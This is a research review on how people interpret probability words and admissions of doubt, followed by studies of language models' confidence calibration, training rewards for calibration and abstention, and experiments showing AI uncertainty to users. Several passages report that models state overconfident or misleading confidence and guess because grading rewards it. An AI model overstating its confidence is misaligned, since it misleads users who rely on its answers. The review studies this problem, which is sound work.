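*Combining probability forecasts* (2019) reports that when people hear from several advisers, they tend to average numerical forecasts but to count verbal ones. Its example is someone who hears several advisers call an event "likely" and concludes that it is "very likely". Either habit can be wrong. Suppose two pharmacists each give a 70% chance that a drug combination is safe. If they have consulted the same leaflet, the second opinion adds nothing and the chance is still 70%. If they started from even odds and have independent evidence, the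 combined chance is about 84%. People seem to choose between averaging and counting according to the format of the forecast, but the right choice depends on whether the advisers share their evidence.

### Tact and the severity bias

Listeners sometimes depart from a word's literal meaning because they consider why the speaker chose it. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed politeness theory from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work. It explains hedges such as "you might be misinformed" by people's concern for "face", the positive image of themselves that they want others to accept. Criticism, orders and bad news threaten face, and speakers can soften the threat by adding a word such as "possibly", even when they have no doubt.

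Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), used this theory to explain the severity bias. When a doctor says a patient will "possibly" develop a condition, people think the condition is more probable if it is more severe. An earlier explanation was that worry draws attention to high probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed that listeners are more likely to hear "possibly" as tact when the news is worse. A doctor who is only being tactful presumably thinks the condition is quite probable.

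In one experiment, 810 adults in France imagined that their family doctor had told them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then imagined the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common there. For each condition, participants rated how well ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had chosen the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news gently.

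| How people understood "possibly" | Insomnia: share of people | Insomnia: best-fitting probability | Deafness: share of people | Deafness: best-fitting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 83% | 57% | 40% | 55% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 17% | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| Everyone | 100% | 59% | 100% | 67% |

The severity bias appears in the bottom row, where the figure is 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. It comes almost entirely from the difference between the two conditions in how many people thought the doctor was being tactful. People who thought the doctor was unsure gave nearly the same figure for both conditions, and the 295 who thought so in both cases gave 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

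This fits the theory well, but the researchers did not control how people understood the doctor. Someone who already thought deafness was probable might have concluded afterwards that he was being tactful. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, addressed this by describing the speaker as blunt or tactful, or by varying how much the people in the conversation needed politeness. They also tested numerical statements, such as "there is a 50% probability that your stocks will lose their value". Some listeners took even these as tact, which changed how large they thought the risk was. The result held for "1 chance in 3" and for probabilities between 30% and 70%. So a speaker who replaces "possibly" with a percentage can't be sure that listeners will take it literally.

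### Whether speakers really soften bad news

If speakers often understate bad news, it is sensible for listeners to adjust for this. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2013) told speakers to be informative, tactful or cautious. Those told to be tactful or cautious conveyed a lower chance of a bad outcome, although the effect depended on whether the outcome was good or bad. But people told to be tactful may not behave as they would without the instruction.

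Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, therefore let speakers choose the phrase. They asked 132 Americans to imagine that a friend's second-hand car had a 50% chance of breaking down, and that a friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Participants picked one of seven phrases to tell the friend, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were tact or not wanting to be proved wrong. Participants also said what percentage each phrase meant to them, so the researchers could work out the probability each speaker had conveyed.

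| Speaker's aim | Car: average probability conveyed | Shares: average probability conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| To say what they thought | 56% | 59% |
| To be tactful | 44% | 52% |
| To be cautious in case they were wrong | 48% | 46% |

The theory predicts that tactful speakers convey a lower probability than informative ones. They did in both scenarios, but the difference for the shares could easily be due to chance. The difference for cautious speakers was clear for the shares but not for the car. So two of the four comparisons were not statistically significant, though both effects were clear when the researchers pooled the scenarios.

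The prediction about cautious speakers is also hard to refute, because Sirota and Juanchich expected them to go either too low, for fear of seeming alarmist, or too high, for fear of having missed a problem. In the car scenario, 42% of these speakers went too low and 42% went too high.

Comparison with the true figure of 50% supports the theory less well. Over both scenarios, tactful speakers conveyed about 50.5% on average, while those who said they were just being informative conveyed about 57%. A listener who recognized the tact and raised the estimate would therefore have ended up too high. However, the tactful speakers' answers varied widely, and half of them chose a phrase below "evenly probable" for the car.

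Listeners may also misjudge speakers' motives. Speakers in this study mostly said they wanted to inform, whereas listeners in an earlier study thought speakers mainly wanted to protect themselves. Sirota and Juanchich note that those listeners were judging experts, who may have more to lose than a friend, and that speakers may describe their own motives too favorably.

### Words that point towards an action

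Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead to opposite decisions. "There is a chance that it will work" directs attention to success, while "it is not certain that it will work" directs attention to failure. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

In 1999, Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a medical treatment to people as having "some possibility" of success or as "quite uncertain" to succeed. People judged the two phrases to mean about the same probability, but they tended to recommend the treatment only when they read the first one. In another experiment, people readily saw that two "uncertain" outcomes are even less certain to happen together, but they made more mistakes about joint outcomes with positive phrases, which stress that something could happen. They reasoned better with positive phrases when judging whether at least one of two outcomes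 would happen.

Teigen and Brun concluded that words differ from numbers more by suggesting what to infer than by being vague. This complicates the case for a fixed scale. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the painkiller is safe. "Very likely safe" and "not certain to be safe" are both true, but the first nudges people towards taking it and the second towards leaving it. The first suits the neighbour and the second the woman, so a pharmacist who doesn't know what is at stake for them cannot choose the right direction for both. Sirota and Juanchich gave their speakers only positive phrases to keep direction from affecting the choice, so their results leave out one of the easiest ways to soften or sharpen a message.

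### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Many experts avoid expressing uncertainty because they fear the public will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people in total. The experiments measured trust in a number separately from trust in the people who produced it.

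The first experiment used figures for UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India and the rise in global temperature. Some people read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range had no clear effect on trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by one point on a scale from 1 to 7, and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

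*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries saw an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. In the second, 2,309 people in the UK saw a figure for daily deaths, either for the past week or for the week ahead.

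| Change in trust compared with the estimate alone (7-point scale) | Number, with a range | Number, with a sentence | Source, with a range | Source, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | no clear change | −1.01 | no clear change | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | no clear change | −0.12 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | no clear change | −0.36 | no clear change | no clear change |

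The fear of losing trust therefore looks exaggerated, at least when the speaker gives a range. Whether the figure concerned the present or the future made little difference. In the experiment on migration, a contested subject, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less from the start but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. Kerr and colleagues cite one contrary result, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists. Admitting doubt did not increase trust in any of these experiments.

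The comparison between numbers and words is not quite fair, because the range gives the size of the uncertainty and the sentence does not. A reader told only that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" may reasonably imagine a bigger error than the true one. The experiments show that an unspecified warning reduces trust more than a range does, but not that all verbal expressions of uncertainty reduce trust more than numbers. A single word such as "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make people think the figure was less certain.

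Trusting a number less can also be the right response, because an uncertain number deserves less weight. Readers' trust should depend on how uncertain the number is, but the results on this are less reassuring. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people did not judge the figure to be clearly more or less certain. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, adding a range did not make the figure seem less certain, even when the forecast of 591 deaths a day came with a range from 371 to 1,081. Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because many readers learn little from them.

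The test on the BBC News website shows the same thing in a real setting. In October 2019, readers of an article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, by a quarter of a point, and did not affect trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The article said that the rate had risen from 3.8%, which lies inside the range, so a careful reader would have doubted whether unemployment had risen at all, but the survey did not ask about that. The 1,531 participants had chosen to take part and already thought highly of the statisticians.

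### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Earlier research suggested that people prefer confident advisers, which would give advisers a reason to hide their doubts. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the adviser's manner from the content of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event and made their own forecasts, then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

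People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advice that contained a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found in all but one study that people also leaned towards an adviser's forecast over their own when the forecast came with a confidence interval.

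A possible explanation is that people hear "I'm not sure" as a remark about the adviser's competence, but "there is a 70% chance" as a fact about the event. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) describes a related effect of first-person wording, though for certainty rather than doubt. If this explanation is right, an adviser can express as much doubt as the evidence requires without losing authority, as long as the doubt is about the outcome.

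People sometimes prefer advice that expresses less uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also preferred advice with probabilities such as 73% or 85% to advice with figures close to 50%. This preference is a problem for honest advisers, because someone who believes the chance is 52% does best under the Brier score by saying so, but would please this audience more by saying 73%.

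These studies measured which advice people liked and chose, which is different from how well they acted on it. A client may admire an adviser for giving a 70% chance and then act as if the outcome were certain.

### What may not carry over to a machine

Politeness theory is relevant to chatbots even though they have no feelings or reputation of their own to protect, because the user has feelings and the developer has a reputation. The severity bias depends on what listeners believe about the speaker's motives, whether or not they are right. If a user thinks that a chatbot is only reporting its estimate, the French results suggest that she will read "possibly" in much the same way for deafness as for insomnia. If she thinks that the developer trained it to break bad news gently, she may raise her estimate of the probability of deafness, just as she would with a doctor. If she suspects that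 the developer fears lawsuits, she might discount the same warning.

The results on trust may depend even more on the speaker. A national statistics office has named staff, published methods and a long record, so readers learn little new about it from one admission of doubt. Someone new to a chatbot may take the same admission as evidence about the whole system. The advice to sound confident while stating the odds is also riskier for a chatbot, because a developer can give it a confident tone regardless of its accuracy.

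A developer could hold one model to a fixed scale of probability words more strictly than Kent could hold his colleagues, although how models actually use such words would have to be measured. Changing how readers interpret the words would be harder. The pull towards 50% and the effect of phrases like "not certain" do not seem to depend on what readers believe about the speaker's motives, so these findings are the most likely to apply when the speaker is a machine.

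## Measurements of whether language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

When a chatbot writes "very likely safe", its user needs to know how often such answers are right. Researchers can check this by collecting many answers, assigning each a confidence figure and comparing the figures with the answers' accuracy. The result depends a good deal on how they obtain the figures.

### How researchers obtain a confidence figure

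The probability that a model gives to the words of its answer measures how likely it was to use that wording, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a model asked whether two medicines are safe together may split its probability among "yes", "that's fine" and "they're safe" without any doubt about the medicines. Models that reason in text before they answer have the opposite problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability of the final words is high even when the reasoning is bad. Developers of commercial models also often keep these probabilities private.

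She could instead ask the same question ten times, let the model's output vary at random, and count how many answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "yes" and "that's fine" count as agreement. Repeated sampling works with any chatbot, but it takes more computation. It also measures only consistency, so it can miss a falsehood that the model has learned and may repeat all ten times.

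Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes fewer resources, and a user could do it too. But the model produces that number the way it produces the rest of its text, so it may reflect habits of phrasing. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B mostly stated a few values, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and were overconfident.

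Finally, a researcher can look for hedges in an ordinary reply and convert each one to a probability, using a table of the probabilities people take hedges to mean. This doesn't require asking the model how confident it is, but it assumes that models use these words as people do.

### A comparison on the same questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer with a confidence figure, then, in a second request, rated the probability that the answer was true. It then answered the question three more times, and the researchers counted how many of the new answers matched the first.

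In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Source of the confidence figure | DeepSeek: discrimination | DeepSeek: calibration error | Sonnet: discrimination | Sonnet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
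| Probability of "true", asked afterwards | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three new answers | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The method that needed the least computation did surprisingly well. Agreement among sampled answers did worst, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three new answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Three extra answers allow only four possible scores, which puts this method at a slight disadvantage, and with so few errors none of the figures is precise.

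The researchers then kept each answer fixed and changed only how they asked about it. In one version they asked for the chance that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and in another they asked for the chance that it was wrong. Confidence moved by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points from the original rating, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%. The neighbour in the painkiller example has the same threshold. If medical questions behaved like trivia, a developer who rephrased a hidden instruction would change the neighbour's advice in up to one case in eleven.

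Meyer and colleagues also found that part of the apparent overconfidence came from the grading. Automatic matching marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but four of these were right (one said "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell"). A confident right answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident error, so studies that don't check their grading may make models look more overconfident than they are.

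When the models rated their own answers, discrimination was between 0.92 and 0.96. Yona and colleagues reported 0.70 to 0.85 as typical, but scores on different questions are hard to compare. Servajean and Servajean (2026) explain in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a system that is better at a task also has better information for judging its own answers. They therefore use a measure from psychology that divides the sensitivity implied by the confidence ratings by the system's sensitivity on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the answers.

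The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a sentence was missing a "the". The ratio was between 0.5 and 1 for every model on every task. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5's sensitivity was more than double that of the other two models, but its ratio was not clearly better. In a separate experiment, the researchers warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and all three shifted their decisions in the appropriate direction.

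The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting studies on whether models can judge their own answers well. Differences in the questions, prompts and measures could explain some of the disagreement.

### Why training can produce overconfidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which tends to make its probabilities well calibrated. If the model systematically gave some group of statements too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated after this first stage and much less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

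A model can be well calibrated after the first stage of training and still make false statements. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model states should be wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but later training does little to reward that answer.

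Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* points for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing never lowers its score. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while a second gives the same 60 correct answers and guesses on the other 40, getting four right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

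They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. A target of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 90% makes it 9. With a 50% target, the honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser drops to 28. The woman with the sore back faces a test of this kind, since her loss of 20 against a gain of 1 corresponds to a target of 20/21, or 95.2%. Kalai and colleagues want the target printed in the question because a model that is best at one penalty may not be best at another. If the model knows the target, it can adapt.

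Test scores affect a model only through developers' efforts to improve them, but many developers also use the same 1-or-0 score as the training reward. This scoring is a better explanation for why models guess than for why they sound sure, since a model could add "I'm 10% sure" to its guesses without losing points. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) similarly notes that a reward based only on correctness does not depend on confidence, so it penalizes confident errors no more than tentative ones.

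Human raters may push models' stated confidence upwards. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that raters penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the programs that developers train to predict these judgements also favour confident, fluent answers, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. The raters may have objected more to how the uncertainty was expressed than to the uncertainty itself. In experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, people rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure" but not for giving a numerical probability.

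Later evidence also suggests that the training stages after text prediction worsen calibration. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 small open models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions were significantly worse calibrated. Instruction training combines several steps, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline comes from raters.

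OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less but that hallucinations remain hard to eliminate. A model that makes fewer errors is not necessarily better at warning about the errors it still makes.

### Teaching models from examples

Steyvers and colleagues tried to make models' stated confidence match their accuracy by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They had each model answer a question several times and measured how often the most common answer came up. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement had been correct, and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. The fine-tuned model could state its confidence after answering only once.

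On new questions from the subjects used in training, the GPT model's calibration error fell by 0.57 on average and its discrimination rose by 0.17. On school-maths problems, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from the model's stated confidence. Like sampling, the method gives too much confidence to misconceptions that the model repeats every time. If unanimous answers are right 95% of the time, the model learns to state about 95% confidence for all of them.

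The gains were smaller in medicine, law and a test of common misconceptions, none of which had been part of the training. They also did not carry over reliably to the closely related task of picking which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. Training on that task did not reliably improve the model's stated confidence either. If the model had learned a general ability to judge its own accuracy, each kind of training should have helped with both tasks. Training on both together produced broader gains, but a developer can't assume that a model whose stated percentages match its accuracy will also choose well which of two cases to send to a pharmacist.

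### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

Damani and colleagues changed the reward in reinforcement learning instead. Their model states a confidence *q* with each answer and receives

1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right, and 0 − *q*² if it is wrong.

This reward is the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

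With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive, but it would not do so with every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A model that tried to answer correctly, had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

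*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this reward to the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose. The connection assumes that users' targets *t* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the software shows an answer only to users whose target is no higher than the stated confidence. If a right answer earns 1 − *t* points and a wrong one loses *t*, the average score over all users is exactly half the reward above. So training a model to state good confidence figures also, in effect, trains it to serve users with different targets at once, such as the woman and her neighbour.

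Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs beforehand. They then tested the model on these questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error, other sets | Discrimination, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
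| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers. This and its discrimination of 0.50 suggest that the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its calibration improved on the training task only because it got more answers right, and its calibration worsened on the other sets. The new reward reduced accuracy very little and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy remained on the other sets. The model could also still state high confidence in several answers that contradicted each other.

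Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same reward to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with less success. Calibration error fell, but discrimination did not rise. They attribute this to the model's tendency, before this training, to state high confidence. In the three models they examined at that stage, fewer than 5% of responses stated confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence is rarely rewarded for doing so. The model therefore shifted its stated confidence among a few high values until the average roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

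To address this, they first fine-tune the model so that it starts reinforcement learning already using the whole confidence scale. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, it learns to state 70% after a right attempt and 20% after a wrong one, which still averages 40%. They also give each confidence level equal weight in the training examples. Across 16 tests, this improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same bunching at high values in several other methods, so the problem is not limited to one reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a different approach that also uses the confidence the model expresses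 during its reasoning.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also reward a model for saying "I don't know." In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But a fixed reward again sets the same confidence threshold for every user.

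He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target the request states, using the penalty from Kalai and colleagues. In an earlier attempt, the model had behaved the same at every target. The paper traces this to a routine training step that compares several responses to one question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division gives a 9-point penalty the same effect as a 1-point penalty. They removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating by shrinking all rewards at high targets as training went on.

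The model then responded to the target. When He and colleagues raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This improves control, but a user who asked for 90% and got 81% would get wrong answers nearly twice as often as she had accepted. Given the woman's stakes, taking a painkiller with an 81% chance of being safe has an expected loss of about 3.

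### Whether models use probability words as people do

All of this training concerns numbers and refusals, but chatbots usually express doubt in words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier psychological studies into a table of the probabilities that people attach to 115 words and phrases, such as 0.50 for "toss-up" and 0.99 for "definite". They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use phrases from a list of such terms when answering maths, science and medical questions, then converted the phrases into numbers with the table.

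The converted figures, based on what people take the models' phrases to mean, separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. GPT-4o's phrases did better than its token probabilities or semantic entropy on one set of science questions, but worse than chance on school maths.

Duan and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to differences in meaning. The models often attached much less uncertainty to words like "possible" than people do, so a reader who took the word in its ordinary sense would trust the answer too little. The researchers propose using each model's record of right and wrong answers to learn a table that converts its words to numbers. With these tables, a single reply gave about as good a signal as methods that need many samples. This helps software that decides whether to show an answer or send it to a person.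 The user still sees "possible", however, so the developer would also have to change the word or print the number beside it. The models chose their words from a supplied list, and their spontaneous hedges may be less informative.

### Whether models are unsure where people are

Moore and colleagues tested whether chatbots are most likely to be unsure about the questions that people find hard, as a user might assume. They compared the spread of the models' probabilities over possible answers with the spread of people's answers to the same questions. The questions included 504 on reading comprehension, 421 on general knowledge and 8,724 on opinions and preferences. For general knowledge, they also used people's response times as a sign of hesitation.

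The correlation was generally positive but weak to moderate, and instruction training weakened it further. The researchers predicted human uncertainty better from the models' internal activity than from their output probabilities, so the models contained information about what people find difficult that was not fully reflected in those probabilities. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have.

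A weak correlation between a model's confidence and a doctor's is not necessarily a fault. If the model is rightly confident where the doctor hesitates, each can make up for the other's weaknesses. But the doctor can't use her own sense of difficulty to guess when the model needs checking, so she has to rely on the model's stated confidence.

### What did they mean?

In the studies so far, researchers could usually mark an answer right or wrong. People also ask chatbots questions where the evidence supports several interpretations, such as why a friend has gone quiet or a supervisor seems cold. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short prompts of this kind about romance, teachers, workplaces and friendships, half in the first person and half about someone else. In March 2025 they sent each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, with an instruction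 describing the situation as ambiguous.

Only 9 of the 72 responses left several interpretations open. To count, a response had to say that the matter was unresolved, avoid settling on one interpretation, and give no advice that assumed one. The most common failures were giving advice that assumed one interpretation and hedging the wording around a single conclusion. Each appeared in 63 responses. Claude's responses hedged in this way most often, in 22 of 24 cases, so a search for words like "maybe" would have made them seem more uncertain than they were.

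The figure of 9 depends on a strict standard for advice. In one case, a friend had not repaid a debt, and Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". The researchers counted this as closing the question, partly because the reply had already leaned towards one explanation. But a good adviser who was quite unsure what had happened might also suggest asking the friend, since that is the obvious way to find out. A narrower count, of responses that presented one account of what had happened, is harder to dispute. It includes 29 responses, or 40%, in which the model either built on the user's suspicion or replaced it with another story.

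Models built on the narrator's suspicion in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample this small. The first author coded the responses, and the study reports no measure of agreement between coders. The models are now old, and each had only one turn, so none could ask a question and then use the reply.

Some of this doubt is due to ordinary missing knowledge. The supervisor knows why she was cold, so the user could reduce that doubt by talking to her. Doubt about whether her coldness was unfair is closer to what Delacroix and colleagues call hermeneutic, because two people who knew all the facts might still disagree. None of the training methods above would teach a model to handle this second kind of doubt, because each needs an answer that someone can mark right or wrong.

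## Experiments with numbers, charts and marks that show AI uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Researchers have shown people percentages, ranges, charts, labels, shaded words and diagrams beside an AI system's advice, then measured how they responded. Many of these displays changed how much people relied on the advice, but few clearly made their decisions more accurate.

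### How the experiments work

In the standard design, a person makes a decision alone, sees advice from an AI system, and then decides again. Some participants see only the advice, while others also see how uncertain it is. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor experiment. When the decision is a number, they usually measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

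If a woman values a house at $300,000, the AI estimates $400,000 and she changes her estimate to $350,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Some researchers skip the first decision to save time, but then they can't tell whether a person who agreed with the AI followed its advice or already had the same opinion.

People can agree with an AI more often without making better decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three people review its answers and choose the opposite whenever they reject one.

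| Reviewer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Wary | 68 | 10 | 78% | 78% |
| Selective | 76 | 12 | 88% | 84% |

The wary reviewer catches the most errors, but she also rejects twelve right answers and would have done better to accept everything. If she would have scored 65% alone, the AI still helped her a lot. Her result would therefore count as a success in a study that compared her with people working alone, but as a failure in one that compared her with the AI. If the selective reviewer would also have scored 65% alone, he is the only one who beats both the AI and his own unaided score. Beating both is the hardest test, and it gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

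Accuracy also counts every error equally, which can be misleading when an AI system accuses someone. Suppose software gives an 80% chance that a student cheated. If a teacher thinks punishing an innocent student is nine times as bad as catching a guilty one is good, she should act only above 90%. Rejecting the software's 80% accusations lowers her accuracy but is correct by her own values. Researchers therefore need to know how bad people consider a false accusation before calling it a mistake to reject a confident one.

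### Whether a probability helps

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues gave 445 people descriptions of individuals and asked them to predict, for example, whether a student would pass a class. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a chart of the AI's uncertainty. Each person answered 40 questions and learned the right answer after each one.

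The prediction alone improved accuracy a great deal. Adding the chart improved it slightly more, though this further gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the chart also had the best match between their confidence and accuracy, and they took no longer to answer.

In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested four charts on 600 new participants. The charts showed either a single probability or a distribution, drawn as either a needle or dots. They had predicted that the distribution would help more, and that dots would be the best way to show it, but neither what the chart showed nor how it was drawn affected participants' accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. No group saw the prediction without a chart, so the evidence that a chart helps at all comes from the first experiment.

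Very few participants did better than the AI. Two of 150 did so with the prediction alone, 7 of 148 with the chart, and 34 of 600 in the second experiment. Some of them were probably lucky, since each answered only 40 questions. They had the same information as the AI, so they had little to add. A doctor who can examine a patient might gain more from knowing when the AI is unsure.

Marusich and colleagues describe their probabilities as well calibrated, but their check doesn't establish this. They confirmed that the Brier score was low when the AI was right and high when it was wrong. With two possible answers, even an overconfident system would pass this check, because the score for a case is below 0.25 whenever the AI gives the true answer a probability above 50%, and above 0.25 whenever it gives less than 50%.

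A 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people trust the AI in the right cases but did not significantly improve their performance, according to *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025).

### Prediction sets

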